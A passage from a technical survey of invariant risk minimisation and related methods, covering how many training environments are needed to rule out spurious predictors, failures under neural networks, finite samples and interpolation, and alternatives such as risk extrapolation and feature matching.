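IRM ranks the rule that uses both features above the one that uses only the invariant feature. The second row illustrates Theorem 5.3, which Rosenfeld and colleagues include to show that reliance on spurious features can be substantial. Again with at most d_s environments and linearly independent means, an invariant predictor exists that uses only spurious features. If the labels are not very unequal in frequency, it makes fewer errors than the best predictor on the invariant features in every environment where its signal, the mean divided by the standard deviation, is stronger. In this example, the spurious signal is 0.71 in the first environment and 1 in the second, against 0.5 for the invariant feature. In their simulations, this kind of predictor typically kept its advantage until the number of environments reached about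 d_s − d_c.

There is also a geometric reason why two environments were not enough. Let b be the weights of a rule that uses only the two spurious features. Its outputs have the right scale in an environment if

2b·μₑ = σₑ²‖b‖²

This is the equation of a circle through the origin. The two training environments give circles of radius 1 centred on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because they cross at the origin, they must cross at a second point, which is b = (1, 1). The circle for the third environment also passes through the origin but misses (1, 1).

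*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) extends this argument to higher dimensions and to spurious features with more general covariances. The equations then describe ellipsoids. With d_s environments, these meet in an even number of points under suitable conditions. The origin is one of them, so there must be at least one more. Each environment does remove one degree of freedom here, but a spurious solution still remains after d_s environments.

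### At the threshold

One condition in the first part of Theorem 5.1 always fails when there is exactly one more environment than there are spurious features and the spurious means are in general position. The condition requires a ratio, calculated from the spurious means and variances, to differ between at least two environments. But the d_s + 1 means then satisfy only one linear relation, which makes the ratio the same in every environment.

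With d_s + 1 environments, a spurious solution can still survive. In an example with two environments, the invariant feature z_c has mean 1 and variance 1 in both, while the single spurious feature z_s has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The combination 2.414z_c + z_s then has mean 3.414 and variance 6.828 in the first environment, and mean 4.414 and variance 8.828 in the second, so its best coefficient is 1 in both. Its accuracy is 90% and 93%, compared with 84% for the invariant feature, so IRM would select it. This contradicts a corollary stated by Rosenfeld and colleagues, that IRM's optimum is the intended predictor if and only if there are more than d_s environments. The guarantee starts at d_s + 2. In a third environment where z_s has mean −1 and variance 1, the combination's best coefficient would be 0.41, which would rule it out.

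Even so, with ten invariant and ten spurious features, 12 environments meet the threshold whatever the rank of the representation, while Theorem 9 requires between 13 and 40 for ranks of 10 or less. This lower requirement depends on a much more restrictive model of the data.

An experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues roughly matched the theory. They used three invariant features, which allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, and six spurious ones, which allowed almost perfect accuracy until the researchers reversed their means in the test. With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM after the reversal, though it occasionally succeeded with six. With seven or more it did far better. Its success with only seven is consistent with the example above, because the leftover solution exists only for some means and variances. However, training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution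 unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

### Using more information from each environment

IRM compares only the best heads and so discards useful information in the Gaussian model. In the example with two spurious features, only the spurious features have means and variances that differ between the training environments. Invariant-feature subspace recovery uses these differences directly. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* introduced two versions of the method in 2022, and *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extended it to regression and to more than two classes.

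The first version, ISR-Mean, compares the average input for one class across environments. In the Gaussian model, these averages can differ only along spurious directions, so removing every direction in which they differ leaves the invariant features. One environment serves as a baseline and each further one reveals at most one new direction, so the method needs d_s + 1 environments. Wang and Balasubramaniam prove the same number for their regression method. With k classes, each further environment can reveal up to k directions, and the number falls to about d_s/k + 1. For 20 spurious features and ten classes, this reduces the number of environments from 21 to three.

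ISR-Cov, the other version, compares covariances and needs only a constant number of environments, however many spurious features there are. In the example, each spurious feature has variance 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, so both spurious directions can be identified from the difference between the two covariance matrices. These are the same two environments in which IRM produced a spurious rule. If the variances were equal across environments, the difference would be zero and the spurious directions could not be identified from it.

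Chen and colleagues allow the spurious features to be correlated. They assume that each environment's spurious covariance is the sum of an arbitrary matrix of bounded size and a random matrix. Even if the arbitrary matrix is chosen adversarially, the random one makes it very unlikely that the same spurious direction looks stable in many environments.

Iterative feature matching divides the environments into separate groups and uses one group per round. Each round looks for the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, match across the group, and keeps only those for the next round. Each round uses a new group because a combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. A few environments are enough to remove a constant fraction of the remaining spurious dimensions, say half, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of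 d_s. The number of environments grows at the same rate, apart from further logarithmic factors.

The guarantee holds with high probability, but assumes unlimited data per environment and that the user knows the number of invariant features. Chen and colleagues also mention a method that needs only a constant number of environments in their model. They call it extremely brittle because it relies on details of the model that would not hold for other data. Even with the random covariances, IRM can select a predictor based only on spurious features when there are d_s environments or fewer.

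In a simulation with three invariant features, 32 spurious features and 3 to 15 environments, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared. An existing method that matches feature means and covariances also needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM.

All of these classification methods assume that the invariant features have the same distribution, given the label, in every environment. IRM requires only that the expected label given the features stays the same. A cause of the label may satisfy IRM's condition but not the stronger one. For instance, a risk factor for a disease may be much more common in some countries than others. If its distribution among people with the disease also varies, these methods would discard it even though it predicts the disease equally well everywhere.

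### Choosing among the original inputs

Two environments can be enough for another reason, if the inputs are already meaningful variables and the method only has to decide which of them to keep. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, study this case. They assume that the label is a fixed linear function of some unknown subset of the inputs, plus noise whose mean is zero given those inputs. Other inputs may be correlated with the noise. The method minimises

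Σₑ E[(Yₑ − β·Xₑ)²] + γ Σₑ Σⱼ (E[(Yₑ − β·Xₑ)Xₑⱼ])²

where β contains the coefficients, γ is the penalty weight, and the sum over j includes only inputs with a non-zero coefficient. The penalty is zero only if the rule's errors are uncorrelated with every input it uses, in every environment. The IRMv1 penalty checks only the correlation between the errors and the rule's output, so it imposes one equation per environment where this method imposes one for each input in use.

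The extra rules in the two-bit model have an IRMv1 penalty of zero, but their new penalty is positive because it squares the entries of the vectors qₑ calculated above.

Fan and colleagues prove that the intended coefficients are the unique solution for a large enough γ if the best linear coefficients differ between at least two environments for every subset of inputs that includes one correlated with the noise on average. The condition doesn't require a particular number of environments, and two can satisfy it. It is also close to the weakest condition possible, because if the data are Gaussian and one of these subsets has the same best coefficients in every environment, that subset fits the definition of invariance as well as the intended one does.

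The modified version of Example 1, where only the variance of X₁ changes, violates the condition because the coefficients on the pair (X₁, X₂) stay the same. A less obvious violation comes from an example of Fan and colleagues:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, ½)

Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, ½)

X₂ ← sY + Gaussian(0, 1)

The best coefficient on X₂ alone is s/(s² + 1), which is the same for s and 1/s. If s is 2 in one environment and ½ in the other, the coefficient is 0.4 in both. X₁ and X₂ then each pass the test separately, although the label's effect on X₂ is four times as large in the first environment.

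Training loss does not distinguish between them either. The rule based on X₁ has a squared error of 0.5 in each environment, and the rule based on X₂ has a squared error of 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second, so both average 0.5. One rule uses a cause and the other an effect, yet they tie exactly, though almost any other pair of values for s would have broken the tie.

Environments that barely differ can satisfy the condition but still be of little use. In a version of the cow and camel problem, Fan and colleagues compare a pair of environments where the background matches the animal 90% and 60% of the time with a pair where it matches 90% and 89% of the time. The second pair needs a much larger γ and much more data.

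### When the data identify a predictor that is hard to find

Choosing among inputs requires searching over subsets of them, and Fan and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the exact minimum of their objective. Gu and colleagues' NP-hardness result, mentioned earlier, makes it unlikely that any fast algorithm could avoid this search in every case.

Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a regression problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. The three variables in a clause have eight combinations of values, seven of which satisfy it. The regression problem has one input for each satisfying combination of each clause, plus one extra overall, so a puzzle with 100 clauses becomes a problem with 701 inputs.

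In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a coefficient of 1. In the second, the correlations between inputs indicate which combinations contradict each other. The coefficients of a subset of inputs stay at 1 only if the subset contains the extra input and exactly one combination per clause, and none of these combinations contradict each other, so finding an invariant subset solves the puzzle.

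Gu and colleagues show that getting within a small relative distance of an invariant predictor is also NP-hard. This differs from the better-known problem of finding a regression that uses few inputs, where fast methods miss the best answer but still predict reasonably well.

These results describe the worst case, which a method can avoid by assuming more about the data. Subspace recovery is fast because its model specifies how the spurious features vary, which reduces the task to linear algebra. Gu and colleagues instead consider the case where the inputs in the intended subset are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. If the data also satisfy the condition of Fan and colleagues, it is enough to regress the label on each input separately and keep the inputs whose coefficient is the same in every environment. With 20 inputs, this takes 20 regressions per environment, compared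 with about a million for all the subsets.

They use this idea to define a penalty on each input that increases with how much its predictions vary between environments. A penalty weight of zero gives ERM, a large enough weight gives the intended rule, and values in between trade accuracy in familiar environments against protection in new ones. A second setting controls how much computation goes into measuring the variation. Increasing it relaxes the assumption about uncorrelated inputs, and at its maximum the method needs only the identification condition of Fan and colleagues.

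## Do the guarantees hold for neural networks and finite data?

The results on how many environments are needed in the linear case assume a linear predictor and exact averages in each environment. Neural networks trained on finite data satisfy neither assumption, and linear rules are often inadequate. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that changes between environments. The relation between X and Y never changes, but the only invariant linear rule always outputs zero.

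### Why counting coefficients stops working

A linear rule has the same coefficients everywhere, so conditions that fix them in training also fix how the rule behaves far from the training data. A neural network, however, can follow different rules in different regions of the input space. Each environment constrains the network only where its examples fall, so even many environments can leave the network's behaviour elsewhere undetermined. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to think of each environment as removing a degree of freedom from a nonlinear model, and they support this with a predictor constructed in their Theorem 6.1.

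The theorem uses the Gaussian model from the linear case. There are d_s spurious features, whose means in environment e are μₑ for one class and −μₑ for the other. The input can now be any function of the features, as long as the features can in principle be recovered from it. In the simplified version, the spurious features have variance 1 in every environment.

The construction relies on a fact about Gaussian data with many dimensions, which is that nearly all examples lie at about the same distance from their mean. Here the squared distance averages d_s and rarely differs from it by a large fraction. A ball of squared radius εd_s around each class mean, with ε somewhat above 1, therefore contains almost all the training data. The predictor has one head, with ERM's weights on all the features, and a representation that changes at the edge of the balls:

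- Inside any ball, the representation passes on the invariant features and replaces the spurious ones with zeros.
- Outside all the balls, it passes on every feature.

The predictor therefore matches the intended one inside the balls and ERM outside them. The share of training data outside is at most

p = exp(−d_s · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

The table gives this bound for ε = 2.

| Spurious features | p | p² |
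|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ |

The penalty in the theorem is the squared gradient of the risk with respect to the whole head. Inside the balls, the head is optimal for the invariant features, and the zeros contribute nothing to the gradient. Only examples outside the balls contribute, so the gradient is of order p and the penalty is of order p². The remaining factor in the penalty grows only in proportion to d_s and the average squared length of the means.

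On the few examples outside the balls, ERM's predictions are usually better than the intended ones, which lowers the training loss by an amount roughly proportional to p. The penalty shrinks faster, with p², so for any fixed penalty weight λ the constructed predictor will often score better once d_s is large enough. With 100 spurious features, fewer than four examples in a million fall outside the balls, so the difference would rarely show up in a real dataset.

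### Where the constructed predictor fails

The trouble starts in a new environment whose spurious mean is far from all the training means and their negatives. If the distance is at least (√ε + δ)√d_s, the predictor matches ERM on all but a share q of the new data, where E is the number of training environments and

q = (2E/(√π δ)) · exp(−δ²)

With five environments and δ = 3, q is about 0.02%. The new environment may also reverse the relation between the spurious features and the label. If the reversed signal is strong enough to outweigh the invariant features, and ERM's weights were reasonably predictive in every training environment, the predictor's error rate is above 97.5% minus q.

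Smaller distances can be enough. Suppose there are 100 spurious features, each with mean 1 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other. With ε = 2, the balls have squared radius 200, and a typical training example is at squared distance 100 from its own class mean. In a new environment where each feature has mean −3, a typical positive example is at squared distance about 500 from the nearest centre. Almost every example is outside the balls, even though δ is only 0.59 and the formula for q gives a useless value above 1.

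However, a new environment that exactly reverses one of the training environments does not make the predictor fail, because its examples fall inside the same balls with the labels swapped, and the predictor ignores the spurious features inside those balls.

Theorem 6.1 proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that gradient descent would tend to find it. A network would have to detect the edge of the training data and switch rules there. Training can produce something similar, as it did in the small transformers that classified familiar strings of parentheses by one rule and unfamiliar ones by another. The constructed predictor also has a small but positive penalty, so the ideal objective with exact averages would still rule it out.

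Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the failure would not occur if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments. But they expect that ERM or robust optimisation would then do just as well as IRM.

### Overlapping supports

Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them. The invariance test does little to constrain the representation when environments share few feature values, as in the earlier example of a country name printed on every photograph.

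The theorem of Toyota and Fukumizu shows what kind of coverage helps. They split the input into X₁ and X₂ and consider every environment in which the label has a given distribution given X₁. Across a set this broad, they prove, a continuous representation can be invariant only if it depends on X₁ alone. The earlier discussion of their theorem mentioned one condition, that invariance in training implies invariance everywhere. The other three are milder:

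- The training environments together cover all possible values of X₁, though no single environment has to.
- The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- The distribution of the label changes continuously with X₁.

For classification, the last condition is instead that at least two labels must be possible at every value of X₁. This excludes problems where the invariant features determine the label completely.

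Coverage of X₁ matters because training doesn't constrain a predictor's outputs at values of X₁ that are missing from the data. Coverage alone doesn't rule out a stable proxy, so the theorem also requires its first condition.

### When invariance extends to unseen environments

Kamath and colleagues partly answer when that first condition holds. They describe each environment by one or more numbers, θ, and ask how the distribution of inputs and labels may change with θ.

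Even if environments change continuously with θ, a predictor that is invariant across some of them may not be invariant across all of them. If the watermark's error rate were 5% for every θ up to ¼ and then rose steadily to 95% at θ = 1, nobody could discover from environments below ¼ that the watermark is unstable, even with data from all of them. Kamath and colleagues prove in Proposition 7 that this kind of failure is possible. They show that there is a continuous family of environments, with θ between 0 and 1, in which the environments below ¼ have a different invariant set from the whole family.

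Proposition 8 replaces continuity with the stronger condition that each probability is an analytic function of θ, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are all analytic. An analytic function that is constant on any interval is constant everywhere, so the watermark's error rate could not stay flat and then start to rise. Under this condition, if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any choice of two or more training environments has the same invariant set as the whole family.

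The proof considers one representation at a time. For each representation, the difference between the expected labels in two environments is an analytic function of the environments' parameters, so it is zero either for every pair of environments or only for a negligible set of pairs. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so the exceptional pairs remain negligible across all representations. The earlier example, in which an effect had the same regression coefficient at s = 2 and s = ½, illustrates an exceptional pair.

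For the scalar test behind IRMv1, the proposition requires far more training environments, such as one for every θ in an interval. This is because the test has to exclude infinitely many predictors, and each could have its own exceptional pairs. The ideal objective needs just as many environments when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

Proposition 8 doesn't contradict Theorem 6.1, because it assumes exact invariance and the constructed predictor is only nearly invariant. But this also limits its practical value. Suppose the watermark's error rate is

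0.05 + 0.9θ²⁰

This is an analytic function that approaches 95% as θ approaches 1, but the rate varies by less than one part in a trillion below θ = ¼. Two training environments in that range would in principle expose the watermark, but detecting the difference would take more than 10²² examples.

### Recovering the hidden variables first

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid searching among all representations. Their method first recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, then works out which of them cause the label, and finally trains a head on those causes alone. Recovering the variables requires several assumptions:

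- The input is a smooth, invertible function of the hidden variables plus independent noise, and this function is the same in every environment.
- The causal graph has no cycles and no further hidden common causes, and the label has the same distribution given its direct causes in every environment.
- Given the label and the environment, the hidden variables follow a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. The distribution has k summary statistics, at least two for each variable.
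- The data contain at least k + 1 combinations of label and environment whose parameters differ enough to make a certain k × k matrix invertible.

Under these and some technical conditions, Lu and colleagues prove that unlimited data identify the hidden variables, except for their order and a separate transformation of each one. The next step relies on the fact that two independent causes of an event become dependent once the event is known. For example, if a lawn is wet and either rain or a sprinkler could have wet it, learning that it didn't rain makes the sprinkler more likely. The method looks for pairs of variables whose dependence increases once the label is known, so it works in this form only if the label has at least two causes. The resulting predictor has the lowest possible worst-case risk.

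The last assumption implies a minimum number of environments. For example, ten hidden variables need at least 20 summary statistics and therefore at least 21 combinations of label and environment. With two labels, this means at least 11 environments. If the label takes many values, one environment may be enough.

The experiments show how far the guarantee is from practice. In one, a random neural network turned two hidden variables into ten inputs. The noise in the spurious variable had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 in testing.

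| Method | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.06 | 221 |
| IRM | 0.08 | 150 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.29 | 28 |

The new method had by far the lowest test error of the three. But the label had a variance of 1, so always predicting zero would have given an error of about 1. When the inputs were linear mixtures of the hidden variables, ERM and IRM made almost no error, while the new method's test error was about 1, no better than always predicting zero.

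### Sampling noise

With a finite sample, even a truly invariant feature looks slightly unstable. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this in the two-bit model, using three environments with α = 0.25 and β equal to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With these exact rates, both the ideal objective and the scalar version return the rule based on X₁. They then change the rates slightly to imitate sampling error:

| True α and β | Perturbed α and β | Expected label when X₁ = 1, after perturbation |
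|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.1 | 0.245 and 0.105 | 0.510 |
| 0.25 and 0.2 | 0.255 and 0.195 | 0.490 |
| 0.25 and 0.3 | 0.251 and 0.302 | 0.498 |

Errors of this size are typical with several thousand examples per environment. The expected labels no longer match exactly, so the X₁ rule fails the test. The scalar version now returns the zero rule. In a real sample, the share of each label would also vary, so the ideal constraint might exclude even constant predictors.

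IRMv1 tolerates small violations only if λ is not too large. For the rule that outputs 0.5X₁, the penalty summed over the three perturbed environments is about 0.00005. Its total training loss is about 0.37 lower than the zero rule's, so the zero rule has the better IRMv1 score once λ exceeds about 7,300. Quadrupling the data would halve the typical sampling errors and raise this threshold fourfold. Kamath and colleagues suggest that increasing λ at a suitable rate as the sample grows may lead to the solution for exact averages. With a fixed sample, increasing λ without limit probably leads to a poor predictor.

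### How much data ERM and IRM need

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) build this tolerance into the constraint. Their version of IRM minimises the training loss among predictors whose average penalty is at most ε. They compare how much data this method and ERM need under two kinds of change between environments.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the expected label given the full input stays the same, so ERM and IRM have the same target predictor. In the other kind of change, a hidden variable causes both the label and a spurious feature, or the inputs include an effect of the label. The expected label given the full input then changes, and ERM relies on the spurious feature even with unlimited data.

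The table gives the number of examples sufficient for each guarantee. H is the number of candidate predictors, L is an upper limit on the loss, L′ is an upper limit on the derivative in the penalty, ν is the acceptable excess loss, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure.

| Change between environments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | (8L²/ν²) log(2H/δ) | the larger of (8L²/ν²) log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2/δ) |
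| Hidden common cause or effect of the label | (8L²/ν²) log(2H/δ), but for the wrong predictor | (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2H/δ) |

For example, with a million candidates, L = L′ = 1, ν = ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give similar sample sizes under covariate shift, about 14,000 examples for ERM and 14,600 for IRM. Under the other kind of change, IRM needs about 28,000. With that many examples, its coefficients are within √ε, or about 0.32, of the intended ones. Halving this distance would take 16 times as much data.

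These guarantees for IRM under the second kind of change cover linear and polynomial models, not neural networks in general. The number of diverse environments they require grows as the number of inputs raised to the degree of the polynomial, so a cubic polynomial with 20 inputs needs on the order of 8,000. Ahuja and colleagues also assume that every candidate's coefficients exceed some minimum size, which excludes the zero rule.

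"Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization? A Sample Complexity Perspective" compares empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on versions of Colored MNIST, using 1,000 to 60,000 training images. The two methods performed similarly under covariate shift. IRM did better in the other versions, where ERM did badly even with more data. But when a hidden common cause linked colour and label, IRM still got 45% of the test images wrong, compared with about 70% for ERM and 50% for random guessing.

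### Why fitting every label removes the penalty

Large networks can often fit all their training labels, which is called interpolation. The IRMv1 penalty then stops distinguishing between features. For squared loss, the derivative in the penalty for an environment with n examples is

(2/n) Σ f(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

If the network fits every label exactly, each f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero, so the training loss and the penalty are both zero in every environment. Neither can be negative, so every such network minimises the IRMv1 objective at any λ, whether it uses the animal, the background or a memorised list of the training images.

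The ideal constraint has the same problem on a sample of photographs. No two photographs are exactly alike, so if a representation keeps the whole image, no feature value appears in more than one environment. A head that memorises the labels is then optimal in every environment, so the constraint excludes almost nothing when the functions are unrestricted. In the two-bit model, which has only four possible inputs, sampling noise instead left almost no predictor that satisfied the constraint exactly.

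With logistic loss, the penalty approaches zero without reaching it. Let the labels be 1 and −1, and let mᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ) be the margin of example i, which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The derivative is

−(1/n) Σ mᵢ/(1 + exp(mᵢ))

If every margin is positive, multiplying all the outputs by larger and larger constants makes each term approach zero. The next table shows this for a network with the same margin on every example.

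| Margin | Training loss | Penalty per environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The penalty peaks at a margin of about 1.3 and falls on both sides. Below that margin, the outputs shrink to almost zero, which is the collapse that Huh and Baidya observed. Above it, the outputs grow without limit, and the training loss falls along with the penalty.

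This problem did not arise in the original Colored MNIST experiment. The IRMv1 network's training accuracy was about 71%, so it had not memorised the noisy labels. The problem is harder to notice when the input determines the label, because the intended predictor then also has zero error.

The training algorithm then determines which of the interpolating networks is learned. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* suggests that stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm, is poorly suited to this purpose. Its built-in biases help large models predict well on familiar data, partly by exploiting spurious correlations.

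### Can any interpolating method be invariant?

Another penalty or training algorithm might be expected to pick out the invariant solution among those that fit every label. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that this can be impossible even for linear rules. In their model, an input with label y is

x = y(μ_c + θμ_s) + Gaussian noise

The perpendicular vectors μ_c and μ_s are the directions of the invariant and spurious signals. The number θ, between −1 and 1, depends on the environment. There are two training environments, one with θ = 1. The inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples.

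Their Theorem 1 concerns rules that fit every label by at least a fixed margin, which can be arbitrarily small. For any target error, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which the following statements each hold with at least 99% probability:

- A two-stage method finds a rule whose worst error rate over all values of θ is below the target.
- A simple average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives a rule that fits every training label.
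- Any rule that a method learns from the data, and that fits every label by the required margin, has a worst error rate of at least 50%.

The theorem requires more than 65 examples per environment, and θ in the second environment must not be too far below zero. The spurious signal must also generally be sufficiently stronger than the invariant signal, but the two can be similar in strength if the second environment has few enough examples.

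The rule that points along μ_c is invariant and fits every label, but it is hard to find. Both directions are random, so the part of a rule outside the span of the training inputs can only be a guess, and it has almost no effect on the rule's predictions. The useful part is a weighted sum of the training examples. In so many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so fitting an example by some margin requires giving it positive weight.

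Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Every example from the first environment includes some of μ_s, so an invariant rule would need a total weight of about zero on those examples. But fitting their labels requires a positive total, so the rule ends up relying on the spurious signal.

The successful two-stage method uses half of the data to fit a separate rule in each environment. It then uses the other half to combine the two rules, requiring the average output for positive examples to be the same in both environments. This second stage has only two weights, so it cannot fit every label, and the constraint affects the result.

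Wald and colleagues compared methods in simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. In low dimensions, IRMv1 and four other methods were much more robust than ERM. As the dimension grew, these five methods fitted every training label and lost this advantage, and IRMv1 became almost indistinguishable from ERM. The two-stage method kept its accuracy. Wald and colleagues also prove that, for linear rules that can separate the training data, the IRMv1 penalty favours large margins, as minimising the logistic loss alone does.

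They saw a similar effect on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained linear rules on random features computed from a frozen, pretrained image network, using a fairness penalty (not IRMv1) meant to equalise the rate of missed positives between the two backgrounds. The penalty worked with few features but stopped working at around 1,000, when the model could fit every label. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap in missed positives by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. The theorem covers only linear rules, and Wald and colleagues leave its extension to neural networks for later work.

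### Sparse and Bayesian versions

Some researchers have instead tried to stop the network from fitting every label. *RELand* (2023), which presents a system for estimating where landmines are likely to be, describes two such approaches. Zhang and colleagues (2021) prune a large network to find a smaller one inside it that relies on invariant features. Zhou and colleagues (2022) propose sparse IRM, which learns a random mask that limits which features the predictor can use.

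Lin and colleagues (2022) use a Bayesian approach that calculates the penalty from a probability distribution over heads instead of a single fitted head. A single head can overfit a small sample enough to make the penalty vanish, but this is harder for a distribution of heads.

*RELand* uses a small model, made by removing several layers from a standard network for tabular data and using a single mask over the input features. This is practical because people have already designed a modest number of meaningful features. Photographs don't come with such features, so the model must be large enough to construct them but still unable to memorise the labels.

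These methods can make the penalty effective again on finite data, but they don't change which predictors are invariant when the averages are exact. A sparse network can still use a stable proxy, and the mask may even be more likely to keep it if it predicts the label better than several intended features together.

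## Do other invariance objectives leave fewer candidates?

Sparse and Bayesian versions of IRM keep its definition of an invariant predictor. Other objectives change the definition or add to it, for example by requiring the risk, or the distribution of the features, to be the same in every environment. Such conditions can rule out unwanted predictors that IRM allows, but several also rule out good predictors that IRM would keep.

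None of these objectives can break an exact tie, because tied predictors give the same outputs throughout training.

### Equal risk in every environment

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in risk between environments. Their simpler method, V-REx, is

minimise Σ Rₑ(f) + λ·Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f)) over f

where m is the number of training environments. Their other method, MM-REx, minimises the worst weighted sum of the risks. The weights add up to 1 but can be negative, down to a chosen limit. If the two risks are 0.2 and 0.3 and the limit is −1, the worst sum is 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. This is the risk in an imagined environment that differs from the first in the same way as the second does, but twice as much. A limit of zero gives ordinary robust optimisation, and lowering the limit indefinitely forces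 all the risks to be equal.

In the two-bit model, requiring exactly equal risk across the training environments always leads to the right rule, the one based on X₁. The risk of any fixed predictor is linear in β, so if it is equal at two values of β, it is the same at all of them, including β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, the colour carries no information about the label, so no predictor has lower risk than the X₁ rule. Since the X₁ rule has the same risk at every β, it has the lowest training loss among the predictors with equal risk.

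This includes the case with α = 0.1, where an extra rule that follows X₂ scored better under IRMv1. That rule fails the test because its losses in the two training environments are 0.151 and 0.167. The variance term that Chen and colleagues add to IRMv1 fixes the problem by penalising this difference. But the penalty has to be large, because ERM's two losses differ by only 0.011. V-REx ranks the X₁ rule above the ERM rule only when λ exceeds about 1,600.

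Equal risk also helps in the earlier example with laboratory tests, where it favours f₁, whose loss never changes, over f₂, whose loss does.

The result is very different in Example 1, where the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The rule v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ has risk

σ²[(1 − v₁ − v₂)² + (1 − v₂)²] + v₂²

This is the same in both environments only if the square bracket is zero, which means v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 1. Requiring equal risk therefore rules out the causal rule, Ŷ = X₁, whose errors are 10 and 20. The only linear rule left is Ŷ = X₂, which relies entirely on the effect.

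Krueger and colleagues derive this failure in a more general version of the example. If only the noise in X₂ varies, requiring equal risk gives the causal rule, but if only the noise in Y varies, it gives the rule based on the effect. They tried subtracting the variance of Y from each risk first, but this did not work. In Example 1, this correction still excludes the causal rule. The best remaining linear rules are Ŷ = 0 and Ŷ = 2X₁, and both have an error equal to the variance of Y.

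The same problem can arise when one environment contains harder examples, such as blurrier scans. Even the best predictor then has unequal risks, and the penalty can favour a predictor that does worse on the easy examples.

Krueger and colleagues' theorem excludes these cases by assuming that the label's noise level is fixed. They consider a linear model whose inputs include all the causes of the label. If interventions set each input to three different values, only the causal coefficients give equal risk. For any other coefficients, equal risk would require the input's value to solve a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions, so a third value rules those coefficients out. With 20 inputs, this takes 60 interventions.

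Requiring equal risk across training environments doesn't rule out a stable proxy. In the watermark example, the shape rule has the same loss in both training environments, and so does the rule based on shape and watermark. Both rules meet the requirement, and the second again has the lower training loss.

Networks that fit every training label also satisfy these objectives, because their risk is zero in every training environment. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues found that training for long enough without the V-REx or IRMv1 penalty still made both penalties very small. The penalties worked best when the researchers increased their weights after the network had learned useful features but before it began to memorise.

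### Features or outputs with a fixed distribution

Joint invariance requires the pair (Φ(X), Y) to have the same distribution in every environment. This implies both the IRM condition and equal risk for any head, so it rules out every predictor that either condition rules out. But it is often far too strict. In Example 1, the variance of Y doubles between environments, so no representation satisfies it, even one that discards the whole input.

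A common compromise is to match only the distribution of the features given the label. This allows the share of each label to differ between environments, but it can still exclude a cause of the label that is more common in some environments than in others.

Huh and Baidya require less. In their objective, only the average output for each label has to match:

Eₑ[f(X) | Y] = Eₑ′[f(X) | Y]

Their trainable version compares one number per environment, Eₑ[f(X)Y]. For a linear rule, this gives linear equations instead of IRMv1's ellipses, so the problem is convex under squared loss. In the two-bit model, the number is aw₁ + bₑw₂, where a and bₑ are the features' correlations with the label. It is the same in both environments only if w₂ = 0, and minimising the training loss then sets w₁ to its correct value, a.

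The new method always reached the right rule in the regression problem where most IRMv1 runs ended at the wrong one. On the version of Colored MNIST with less label noise, its accuracy was about the same as IRMv1's, but its test loss was lower (0.29 compared with 0.47).

The objective assumes that the distributions of the label and of the invariant features don't change. Example 1 violates both assumptions. In that example the number is σ²(v₁ + 2v₂), which is equal across environments only if v₁ = −2v₂. Every rule that meets this condition has outputs uncorrelated with the label, and the best of these rules always outputs zero. IRM would have kept the causal rule.

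### Other ways to enforce the IRM condition

Some methods keep the original condition but test or enforce it differently. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja and colleagues give each environment its own head, wₑ, and make predictions with the average of all the heads. Each head has to be the best response to the others:

wₑ ∈ argmin Rₑ((1/m)(w̄ + Σ w_q)∘Φ) over all heads w̄, summing over every q other than e

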